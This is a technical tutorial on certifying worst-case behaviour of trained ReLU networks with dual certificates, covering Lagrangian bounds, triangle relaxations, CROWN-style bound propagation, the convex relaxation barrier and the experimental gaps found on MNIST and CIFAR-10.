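# Dual certificates as evidence that a trained network meets worst-case behavioural guarantees

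## What a worst-case guarantee says, and what would prove it

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about every output a trained network can produce from a given range of inputs. A dual certificate is one form such a proof can take. It is a list of numbers, or sometimes a function, from which anyone can recompute an upper limit on the network's output without trusting the person or program that found it. The name comes from duality in optimisation theory, where a second problem, built from the first, provides limits on the first one's answer. Certificates are attractive because, as *Neural certificates* (Giacobbe, 2025) observes, checking a certificate of correctness is much simpler than finding one. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the term certifiable machine learning for the wider programme, in which AI systems deliver their results with certificates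 that others can verify.

### The network, the inputs and the specification

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a simple function, the activation function, to each entry of the result. Training sets the weights and biases, which are then fixed and known, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

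A neuron's pre-activation is the number z that enters its ReLU. Pre-activation bounds are a lower and an upper limit on z that hold for every permitted input. They help because a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. If both bounds are positive, the neuron outputs z, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. The analysis is difficult only for neurons whose lower bound is negative and upper bound is positive.

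A guarantee also needs an input set, which contains every input the guarantee covers, and a specification, which states precisely which outputs are acceptable. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, write a specification as a linear inequality, c·y + d ≤ 0, where y is the network's output and the numbers c and d encode the requirement. If a requirement needs several inequalities, each is a separate problem. For an image classifier that gives each label a score, the input set might contain every image within a small distance of a given photograph. If c has +1 for one wrong label, −1 for the right label and 0 elsewhere, and d is 0, the inequality means that no image in the set gets a higher score for that wrong label than for the right one.

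Some things people want from a network don't fit this form. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. People can write down narrower properties, for instance that small changes to a picture don't change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender.

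One very small network will serve as a running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes

y = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The network computes the maximum of its inputs. When x1 is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and y equals x1; otherwise it adds nothing and y equals x2. (Bollig builds the same function from strict layers, with two extra ReLUs to carry x2 forward.) Let x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and let the specification be that y never exceeds 1.2, or y − 1.2 ≤ 0. The largest possible output is 1, so the specification holds. The example is useful for showing how a method might prove this without using the fact that the network computes a maximum.

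### Why trying inputs does not settle the matter

People usually evaluate a network on examples it did not see in training. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that the statistical case for this assumes that future inputs come independently from the same distribution as the test examples. That assumption fails when an adversary may choose the inputs or when conditions change. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so a tester cannot try every input.

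Bollig gives a second network that is a small example of the difficulty. It has the same shape as the layered maximum network, but with untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, like those training produces. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it seems to compute the maximum with slight noise. On the unit square, it outputs 1.062 at (1, 1) and 1.067 at (0, 1). A tester who stopped there might estimate the largest output on the square at about 1.07, but the output at (1, 0) is 1.148. Each trial gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so no number of trials can establish an upper bound.

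Adversarial attacks, which search deliberately for bad inputs, give a tighter lower bound on the worst-case violation than random trials do, but the true worst case may still be worse. Dvijotham and colleagues cite work in which testing against weak attacks led to wrong conclusions about robustness, because a stronger attack would have succeeded.

Four trials, one at each corner of the square, are enough for these two small networks because both functions are convex (they curve only upwards), and a convex function on a square always reaches its maximum at a corner. Checking corners becomes impractical with many inputs, since a box with d inputs has 2^d corners. It can also miss the maximum if the network subtracts some ReLU outputs from others, because such a network can peak anywhere inside the box.

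### Verification as a search for the largest violation

A claim about all inputs can be reduced to a single number, the largest violation, which is the maximum of c·y + d over the whole input set. If this number is zero or less, the specification holds for every input; otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. In the running example, the largest violation is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

With this restatement, which Dvijotham and colleagues use, verification does not require the exact maximum. It is enough to prove an upper bound on the maximum that is no greater than zero.

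The simplest way to get an upper bound is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values. In the running example, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The other term, x2, also lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The bound of 2 is correct, but it is above 1.2, so it doesn't prove the guarantee. For y to reach 2, x2 would have to be 0 in the ReLU and 1 in the other term. The error arises entirely because interval arithmetic doesn't account for x2 having the same value in both terms.

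### How hard the exact problem is

There is strong reason to think that no fast method can always find the true maximum. The exact problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of problems on which every known approach takes exponential time in the worst case.

The proof that Bollig presents starts from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so as to satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or C". With true written as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 0 if all three variables are false and 1 otherwise, so a small network can count the satisfied clauses. A second expression, ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) − 0.5, equals zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out fractional answers. The network can therefore output the full count of clauses, with the second expression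 at zero for every variable, exactly when the clauses have a solution.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the difficulty persists even in networks with one layer and a single output, under conditions on the weights that practical networks easily meet. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that deciding whether the output of a network with one hidden layer stays below a threshold is hard for any input set that contains a solid region, however small.

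*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear, so a brute-force method can solve an easy problem on each region. With d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of regions can grow like n^(kd), which is 10^60 for ten inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The paper proves that no method does essentially better in general, under a standard conjecture about 3SAT.

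A false guarantee always has a short refutation. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows why. Once someone states which ReLUs are on and which are off at the bad input, what remains is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But deciding that a specification always holds is coNP-complete, as Bollig shows, so some true guarantees have no short, quickly checkable proof in any format unless NP and coNP are the same class of problems. Nearly all theorists believe they are different. If so, any kind of certificate that is always short must fail to prove some true guarantees.

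These results are about the worst networks that anyone could construct. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify against a particular specification, and practical work depends on this possibility.

### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Every method that Liu and colleagues survey is sound, but many give up completeness for speed and sometimes return "unknown". Dvijotham and colleagues describe their dual method as sound but incomplete. Interval arithmetic is also sound but incomplete. On the running example, it reaches no verdict even though the specification holds.

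Soundness matters far more than completeness when the result is used as evidence, because an unsound method is worthless as proof. An incomplete method sometimes fails to certify a network that meets the guarantee, so its failure to certify is not a sign that the network is faulty.

### Weak duality and the separating hyperplane

Dual methods get their upper bounds by relaxing the network's own equations. They maximise the output while letting each neuron take any value within its bounds, even if the network could never compute those values together. For each equation, they subtract a penalty from the output, equal to a fixed multiplier times the signed amount by which the chosen values depart from that equation. The penalty can be negative, in which case it raises the total. Values that satisfy the equations incur no penalty, so the true worst case is always among the totals being maximised.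 The maximum is therefore never below the true worst case, whichever multipliers are used. This result is called weak duality, and the multipliers make up the dual certificate.

In the running example, setting all dual variables to zero gives a bound of 2, the same as the interval bound. The maximum occurs at x2 = 1 and a ReLU output of 1, although these values violate the equation that links them. Better values for the dual variables penalize this inconsistent combination and lower the bound.

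The same fact can be shown geometrically by drawing each of the opponent's choices as a dot on a sheet of paper, with the output as its height and the amount by which it breaks the equations as its horizontal position. The choices that the network can really produce lie on the vertical line at zero. If a ruler lies across the paper so that every dot is on or below it, the height at which it crosses that line is an upper bound on the worst case, and its slope is the dual multiplier. With many equations, the picture has many dimensions and the ruler becomes a separating hyperplane, a flat surface with all the dots on one side and the forbidden outcome on the other.

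If the cloud of dots sags at the vertical line and rises on both sides of it, a straight ruler cannot follow the dent, so even the best ruler crosses the line above the highest real output there. The distance between that crossing and the highest real output is called the relaxation gap, and it comes from replacing the network's true behaviour with a larger convex set.

### From single inputs to distributions

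So far the guarantee has concerned single inputs. People who deploy a network often think instead about an average, or the frequency of bad outputs, over a population of inputs whose distribution they rarely know exactly. A guarantee can then bound that average or frequency for every distribution in a class.

The change makes no difference for the broadest such class, which contains every probability distribution that puts all its weight on the input set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of decisions under uncertain probabilities, note that the worst average over this class equals the worst single value over the set. An average cannot exceed the largest possible value. A distribution can also put all its weight on one point, so its average can equal the worst value, or come as close to it as one likes if no point attains it. In the running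 example on the unit square, the average output is at most 1 under every distribution, and a distribution concentrated at (1, 1) attains it.

If no point in the input set violates the specification, the chance of a violation is zero under every distribution on the set. If even one point violates it, a distribution that always picks that point makes a violation certain. A certificate that no input in the set violates the specification therefore also protects against any shift in the distribution, as long as the inputs stay inside the set.

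Suppose the engineers also know the average input, which narrows the class of possible distributions. A certificate that covers every point is still valid, because the narrower class lies inside the broad one, but it may be needlessly pessimistic, since a distribution concentrated on the worst point will usually have the wrong average. Markov's inequality, which Kuhn and colleagues use as their example, shows how much knowing the mean can tighten a bound. If all we know about a quantity is that it is never negative, its chance of reaching 10 could be as high as 100%. If we also know that its mean is 1, that chance is at most 10%. Bounds on individual values can't establish this figure, because the proof depends on balancing rare large values against common small ones. The certificate must therefore contain a term for the mean as well as a limit that holds at every point.

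## How Lagrange multipliers bound a network's worst case

For a guarantee about single inputs, the certificate is a list of numbers called multipliers, one for each equation that the method relaxes. Dvijotham and colleagues showed how to build such a certificate for feedforward networks with almost any activation function. The running example needs only one multiplier, so the full calculation takes a few lines. Guarantees for classes of distributions can need multipliers that are functions instead of numbers.

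### One equation and one multiplier

Let z be the number that enters the ReLU. The network's output is x2 + ReLU(z), and the equation z = x1 − x2 ties z to the inputs. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so z lies between −1 and 1. The relaxation lets z take any value in this range, whatever the inputs are, and subtracts μ times the error in the equation. The quantity to maximise is

x2 + ReLU(z) − μ(z − x1 + x2).

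The bracket is zero on every real run of the network, so by weak duality the maximum of this expression is an upper bound on the output.

Collecting terms separates the inputs from z:

[μx1 + (1 − μ)x2] + [ReLU(z) − μz].

The brackets share no variable, so the largest total is the sum of their separate maxima. For μ between 0 and 1, the bracket with the inputs is largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where it equals 1. The bracket with z consists of two straight pieces that meet at z = 0, so its maximum must lie at −1, 0 or 1. Its values there are μ, 0 and 1 − μ. The bound is therefore

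1 + max(μ, 1 − μ).

At μ = 0 this gives 2, the interval bound. At μ = 1/2 it gives 1.5, and no other multiplier gives a tighter bound, since any μ below 0 or above 1 gives more than 2. The multiplier 1/2 is a complete certificate that the output never exceeds 1.5. The specification requires a limit of 1.2, so this certificate is valid but too loose to prove that the specification holds.

The bound gets no lower than 1.5 because two incorrect values of z raise the total equally. At x1 = x2 = 1, the correct z is 0. Setting z to 1 adds 1 to the output and subtracts a penalty of 1/2, so the total rises by 1/2. Setting z to −1 adds nothing to the output, but the signed penalty is negative, so subtracting it also raises the total by 1/2. A larger μ makes the increase from z = 1 smaller and the increase from z = −1 larger.

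### The same steps in a deep network

A deeper network repeats these steps layer by layer. Let v₀ be the input, and number the hidden layers from 1 to K. Layer k computes

zₖ = Wₖvₖ₋₁ + bₖ and then vₖ = ReLU(zₖ).

The output layer is linear, so the violation c·y + d equals g·v_K + e, where the list of numbers g and the number e can be computed from the last layer's weights. The exact problem is to maximise this violation over the input set while every equation holds.

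Dvijotham and colleagues start by computing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, for instance with interval arithmetic. They then give each linear equation a multiplier μ and each ReLU equation a multiplier λ, and move all the equations into the objective:

g·v_K + e − Σ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖvₖ₋₁ − bₖ) − Σ λₖ·(vₖ − ReLU(zₖ)).

Here μₖ and λₖ are lists with one number per neuron. (The paper adds the penalties where this formula subtracts them, which only reverses the multipliers' signs.) Each variable now only has to stay within its own limits.

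No term now multiplies two different variables together, so the maximisation splits into small separate problems. The input appears only in (W₁ᵀμ₁)·v₀, where the transposed matrix W₁ᵀ maps the layer's multipliers back to its inputs. If the input set is a box, this term is largest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. The same rule gives the value of each hidden output in vₖ, whose coefficient is an entry of Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁ − λₖ, or of g − λ_K in the last hidden layer.

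That leaves one problem for each pre-activation z, with limits l and u: maximise λReLU(z) − μz. If l is negative and u positive, the answer is

max(−μl, 0, (λ − μ)u),

since the maximum again lies at an end of the range or at zero. Adding up all these maxima, together with the constant e + Σ μₖ·bₖ, gives the bound. The running example did without λ because its only ReLU feeds straight into the output, which amounts to setting λ = 1.

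The argument extends with little change to activations other than ReLU and input sets other than boxes. For sigmoid and tanh, Dvijotham and colleagues solve the one-variable problem with calculus. The input set can be any bounded set over which a linear function is easy to maximise. One example is the set of images that differ from a given image in at most ten pixels. The maximum over this set is found by making the ten pixel changes that increase the function most.

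### Searching, stopping and checking

By weak duality, every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the choice affects only how tight the bound is. For any fixed neuron values, the penalised objective is linear in the multipliers. The bound is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex in the multipliers, and every local minimum is a global minimum.

Dvijotham and colleagues search with a subgradient method, which moves each multiplier in proportion to the error in its equation at the current maximum. In the running example, suppose the search starts at μ = 0.1, where the bound is 1.9. The maximum occurs at x1 = x2 = z = 1, and z is too high by 1, so μ should rise. A step of 0.3 raises μ to 0.4 and lowers the bound to 1.6. Another step of 0.3 overshoots to μ = 0.7, where the bound is 1.7 and the maximum has moved to z = −1. A smaller step of 0.2 back to μ = 0.5 gives the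 best bound, 1.5.

All four bounds are valid for the network, so someone who ran out of time after two steps could still use 1.6. Methods that give a valid bound even when stopped early are called anytime methods. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, point out that most standard linear-programming approaches are not anytime, because they return a valid bound only after solving the problem to optimality.

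Someone who receives such a certificate can check it without repeating the search for multipliers. A checker takes the weights, the input set, the specification and the multipliers, recomputes the limits on each neuron, solves the small problems by formula, adds up the results and compares the total with zero. This takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network.

The proof depends on correct limits as well as on the multipliers. In the running example, a false claim that z stays between −0.4 and 0.4 would give a bound of 1.2 at μ = 1/2 and appear to prove the specification. That specification is true, but the same mistake could certify a false one. A checker must therefore derive the limits itself or require proof of them. Interval limits are easy to derive. To get tighter ones, Dvijotham and colleagues treat a neuron as the output and bound it with the same dual. Each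 of these limits needs its own multipliers, and the checker has to verify the limits layer by layer, starting from the first.

The multipliers can come from an untrusted source, because a bad choice only loosens the bound. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains a second neural network to propose them, alongside the network that performs the task. The second network comes with no guarantee of its own. The paper notes that a neural network could not do this if the multipliers had to be optimal or satisfy exact constraints, because its outputs are only approximate.

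### The triangle relaxation

Another route to the same bounds replaces each ReLU with a convex set and needs no multipliers at the outset. A neuron is unstable if its limits satisfy l < 0 < u. For an unstable neuron, the triangle relaxation keeps three inequalities between the pre-activation z and the output v:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With z on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph forms the two lower sides, and the upper side joins the graph's endpoints. A neuron is stable if both its limits are on the same side of zero, and it then needs no relaxation.

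In the running example, the upper side is v ≤ (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = x1 − x2 gives

y ≤ x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This equals the bound from the best multiplier, and the line's slope, 1/2, equals that multiplier. Using the triangle for every unstable neuron turns verification into a linear program. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, their dual is equivalent to the dual of this program, so no choice of multipliers can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation.

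Bunel and colleagues use the triangle to reduce the number of multipliers. Their method, Lagrangian decomposition, makes two copies of each layer's pre-activations. One copy satisfies the linear equation that produces it, and the other satisfies the triangle inequalities of the ReLU applied to it. The only multipliers penalise differences between the copies, so λ is not needed. They prove that, for the same μ, their bound is at least as tight as the one from the dual with both μ and λ, although the two duals have the same optimal value.

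In the running example with μ = 1/2, relaxing the ReLU's output as well, with λ = 0, would have given a bound of 2.5 instead of 1.5. The advantage of decomposition is that it prevents this kind of loosening during the search. It also suits graphics processors, and Bunel and colleagues used one to solve several hundred of these linear programs at once.

### Multipliers from a single backward pass

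A linear program with a variable for every neuron is slow to solve, and checking robustness requires solving one for each wrong label of each image. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) instead compute a reasonable set of multipliers in one pass from the output back to the input.

The pass begins with λ_K = g. At each neuron, it converts λ into μ using the rules in the table. It then sets λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀμₖ and moves to the previous layer.

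| Neuron | μ | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always off (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always on (l ≥ 0) | λ | 0 |
| Unstable, λ ≥ 0 | λu/(u − l) | −lμ |
| Unstable, λ < 0 | αλ, for any α from 0 to 1 | 0 |

These rules follow from the small problems. Setting λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀμₖ makes the coefficients of the hidden outputs zero. For an unstable neuron with positive λ, the candidates −μl and (λ − μ)u are equal when μ = λu/(u − l), which makes the larger of the two as small as possible. If λ is negative, every μ between λ and 0 makes the neuron's own contribution zero, but the choice of μ still changes the multipliers passed to earlier layers.

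The backward pass closely resembles backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, and Wong and Kolter describe it as a dual network. They fix α at u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side, which makes the whole pass linear. They reuse the pass to compute limits for one layer after another.

Even these fixed multipliers can give much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, which passes intervals from layer to layer. In a random network with four hidden layers and slightly perturbed inputs, the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. Wong and Kolter's relaxation gave bounds close to that range, while interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47. The relaxation became much weaker as the perturbation grew, because more neurons became unstable.

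The usefulness of the bound depended on how the network was trained. Wong and Kolter tested classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, letting every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a normally trained network, the certified limit on the error rate was 100%, which rules nothing out. When they trained a network to minimise the certified bound, the limit fell to 5.82%, and a strong attack achieved an error rate of 4.11%. This training also raised the ordinary test error from 1.07% to 1.80%.

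*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduces CROWN, which makes a similar backward pass with lines instead of multipliers. CROWN writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces each ReLU with a line. For an upper bound, it uses the triangle's upper side where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and a line αz below the ReLU where the coefficient is negative. Repeating this until only the inputs remain gives a linear function that is never below the network's output, and its maximum over the input set is the bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) puts such methods and the dual ones in a single framework, where the backward pass is a quick, greedy way to get a valid bound.

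CROWN changed the choice of α, setting it to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gives both lines the slope u/(u − l). In tests by Zhang and colleagues on large MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) networks, CROWN certified perturbations 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did. It could handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

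### Choosing the slopes to suit the specification

CROWN's rule uses only a neuron's own limits to set the slope, but the best slope also depends on the property being proved. The running example computes the maximum of two numbers, so y ≥ x1 and y ≥ x2. To prove y ≥ x1, a verifier must show that x1 − y, which equals z − ReLU(z), is at most zero. Replacing the ReLU with αz gives (1 − α)z, whose maximum is 1 − α, so the proof succeeds only at α = 1. To prove y ≥ x2, the verifier must show the same for x2 − y, which equals −ReLU(z). The replacement gives −αz, whose maximum is α, so this proof succeeds only at α = 0.

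No fixed slope α proves both claims. Wong and Kolter's choice of 1/2 gives a bound of 0.5 for each claim, which proves neither. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, which proves y ≥ x1 but gives a bound of 1 for the other claim, too loose to prove it.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead treats the slopes as adjustable parameters, an approach now known as α-CROWN. The program computes a bound with one set of slopes, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten it, moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back into that range, and repeats. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so this search can also stop at any time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies the method to networks for data transmission, reports that each step requires one full backward pass.

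If the limits on every neuron are held fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle's linear program. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can do better than a program with fixed limits, because the slopes also enter the calculation of the limits. Adjusting all the slopes together can therefore shrink the triangles during the search. However, slopes from successive layers multiply one another, so the problem is no longer convex and gradient descent may settle on slopes that are not the best. Dvijotham and colleagues had avoided this difficulty by keeping μ and λ as separate variables.

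Other activation functions need their own lines, which researchers long derived by hand for each function. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. They take a line of any slope m and shift it up until it lies above the activation function f everywhere between l and u. The required shift is the maximum of f(z) − mz over that interval, which is the dual's one-neuron problem with λ = 1 and μ = m. Their method covers functions such as GELU, which many language models use, and it verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing tools.

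### From two pixel units to current tools

Dvijotham and colleagues tested their dual on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with tanh and sigmoid activations, allowing 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong label. The certified limit on the error rate nearly matched the rate that an attack achieved for very small perturbations, up to two pixel units on a scale where 26 units correspond to a change of 0.1. The gap widened for larger perturbations. Networks trained to be verifiable, such as Wong and Kolter's, already had useful guarantees at 26 units, but the dual had the advantage of working on networks that had not been trained for verification. It also gave some of the first informative bounds for CIFAR-10.

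These experiments date from 2018, and backward passes with optimised slopes have since become the standard tool. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a current implementation. Luna finds the unstable neurons with interval arithmetic and tightens their limits with CROWN passes. It then optimises the slopes separately for the lower and upper bounds on the output. If a step would loosen a neuron's limits, Luna keeps the tightest limits found so far.

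LeCates and Wu ran Luna on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 neural network verification competition, with 20 optimisation steps per bound. The networks had from about a hundred to 67 million parameters. Within 300 seconds on ordinary processors, Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 problems. auto_LiRPA, the bounding library behind the top two entrants in the last two competitions, did so for 1,887. On a graphics processor, both finished every problem, and Luna averaged 13 seconds per problem on image classifiers with millions of parameters. These are counts of completed calculations, which may still end in "unknown". Like other leading tools, Luna uses floating-point arithmetic, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding error.

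When the bounds are too loose, complete verifiers use them inside branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the best-known of these tools, splits the problem into cases and bounds each case again, using extra multipliers, called β, for the constraints that define the cases. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. One backward pass takes little compute, so a verifier can recompute a loose bound on many smaller pieces of the problem.

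## Why relaxing one neuron at a time leaves a gap

In the running example, even the best multiplier gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output, although the true maximum is 1. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that every method that relaxes one neuron at a time has a limit of this kind, and they measured the gap between that limit and the true value on trained networks.

### Where the extra 0.5 comes from

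At x1 = x2 = 1, z is 0, so the ReLU's correct output v is also 0. But the triangle's upper side, v ≤ (z + 1)/2, allows any v up to 0.5, so the relaxed output reaches 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The triangle has to contain this false point because it is convex. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on the ReLU's graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains their midpoint, (0, 0.5). The same two values of z, −1 and 1, kept the dual bound from going below 1.5.

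The picture of dots and a ruler gives the same number. A dot's horizontal position is the error in the equation, z − (x1 − x2), and its height is the output. The highest dot is at height 1 when the error is −1 or 0, and at height 2 when the error is 1. A ruler that stays on or above the two outer dots must cross the vertical line at zero at 1.5 or higher, since 1.5 is halfway between 1 and 2. The real maximum is the height of the middle dot, 1, which is 0.5 lower.

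The relaxation has lost the connection between z and x2. If x2 is 1, z cannot be positive, so the ReLU outputs 0. But the triangle depends only on the range of z over the whole square, which runs up to 1 because of the input (1, 0). *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) works through this same network and adds the constraint v ≤ 1 − x2, which also involves x2. This constraint holds because x1 is at most 1, and it gives the exact bound, y = x2 + v ≤ 1.

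For a neuron with limits l < 0 < u, the triangle's height above the ReLU at z = 0 is −lu/(u − l). Limits of −1 and 1 give 0.5, limits of −0.1 and 0.1 give 0.05, and limits of −0.01 and 1 give about 0.01. The triangle is therefore thin if the neuron's range is short or barely crosses zero. In a deep network, later weights scale the error from each neuron, and the error widens the limits on later neurons, which makes their triangles thicker.

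*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of looseness. Geometric loss comes from enclosing a layer's reachable pre-activations in a box, which usually contains combinations that no input produces. Functional loss comes from using lines that are looser than necessary over that box. The paper shows that α-CROWN, with its best slopes, has no functional loss, so its looseness comes from the boxes. A box can extend far beyond the reachable set. If that set is an n-dimensional ball, the corners of the tightest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for a layer of 100 neurons.

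### The convex relaxation barrier

The framework of Salman and colleagues covers every method that replaces an activation function with the region between a convex function below it and a concave function above it, over the neuron's own limits. The tightest such region is the smallest convex set that contains the function's graph. For a ReLU this is the triangle. For tanh, its boundary is made of two straight edges and parts of the curve. The best bound these tightest regions can give is the convex relaxation barrier. Interval arithmetic, Wong and Kolter's dual network and CROWN all fit the framework, so none of them can give a tighter bound.

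Two theorems show that better multipliers cannot get past the barrier. The first, strong duality for the relaxed problem, shows that the best multipliers give exactly that problem's optimum. In the picture, relaxing the neurons fills in the dent, so a ruler can rest on the highest point of the vertical line.

The proof has to exclude the case in which the only ruler touching this point is vertical, because a vertical ruler has no finite slope and so gives no multiplier. Textbooks usually exclude it with Slater's condition, which requires some point to satisfy every inequality with room to spare. Neural networks can violate this condition. For example, a neuron with zero weights and a bias of −1 always has z = −1. If its loose limits are −1 and 1, the triangle has zero height at that z, which leaves no room. Salman and colleagues instead assume that the bounding functions have limited steepness,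 and prove that small errors in the constraints can then improve the optimum by at most a constant times the size of the errors. The top edge of the cloud therefore cannot rise infinitely steeply next to the vertical line, so a ruler with a finite slope exists.

The second theorem concerns the dual of the original, non-convex problem. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved that this dual does no better than the triangle on ReLU networks, even though its small problems use the true ReLU. Salman and colleagues extend the result to other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh, step functions and polynomials, and to max pooling (a layer that keeps the largest value in each group of neurons) when the groups don't overlap.

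Each small problem maximises the linear expression λv − μz over the points (z, v) on the ReLU's graph. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of points on the graph. A linear function's value at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The maximum over the triangle therefore equals the maximum over the graph for any λ and μ. In the running example, with λ = 1 and μ = 1/2, the expression equals 0.5 at (−1, 0), at (1, 1) and at the false point (0, 0.5). For general activation functions, the paper gets the same equality from the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a standard result of convex analysis.

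Together, the theorems imply that the relaxed problem, its dual and the dual of the original problem have the same optimal value. In the running example this value is 1.5, so no choice of multipliers for these equations can prove a limit below 1.5, including the specification's limit of 1.2.

The barrier depends on the limits for each neuron, and tighter limits lower it, which is how α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program with fixed limits. The barrier is lowest when a linear program also computes every neuron's limits, layer by layer. α-CROWN cannot improve on the resulting bound, because its own limits come from the same relaxation and are at best equally tight.

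### How large the gap was on trained networks

This lowest barrier is slow to compute because it takes two linear programs for each neuron and each image, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. Salman and colleagues estimated that a network of 10,000 neurons and ten images would need roughly 100,000 programs, or about 11 days at ten seconds each. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers used more than 22 CPU-years, spread over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

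One experiment measured robust error on MNIST. Robust error is the share of test images that the network can be made to misclassify by changing each pixel by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and a certificate gives an upper bound. The researchers also ran an exact solver for up to an hour per problem. Where the solver ran out of time on some images, it gives only a range for the error. The greedy dual in the table is Wong and Kolter's single backward pass. All the networks have the same architecture, MLP-B, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

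| Training and ε | Error on unchanged images | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Greedy dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the dual bound, 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
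| Against the dual bound, 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has altered. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the true robust error is at most 34.37%, so the best triangle bound overstates it by at least 27 percentage points. Replacing the greedy dual with the best triangle bound lowers the certified error by less than ten points. Most of the looseness therefore comes from the relaxation, and a better search for multipliers would not remove it.

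Another experiment used ten images from each dataset to find the largest ε that each method could certify. For a small convolutional network with normal training on MNIST, the average certified ε was 0.015 with the greedy dual and 0.019 with the best triangle bound, while the attack needed 0.053 to succeed. Across the MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the ε needed for the attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was roughly 1.5 to 2. Untrained networks with random weights had ratios of 2 to 3, so ordinary training does not create the gap. These ratios may overstate the looseness somewhat, since a stronger attack might succeed with smaller changes.

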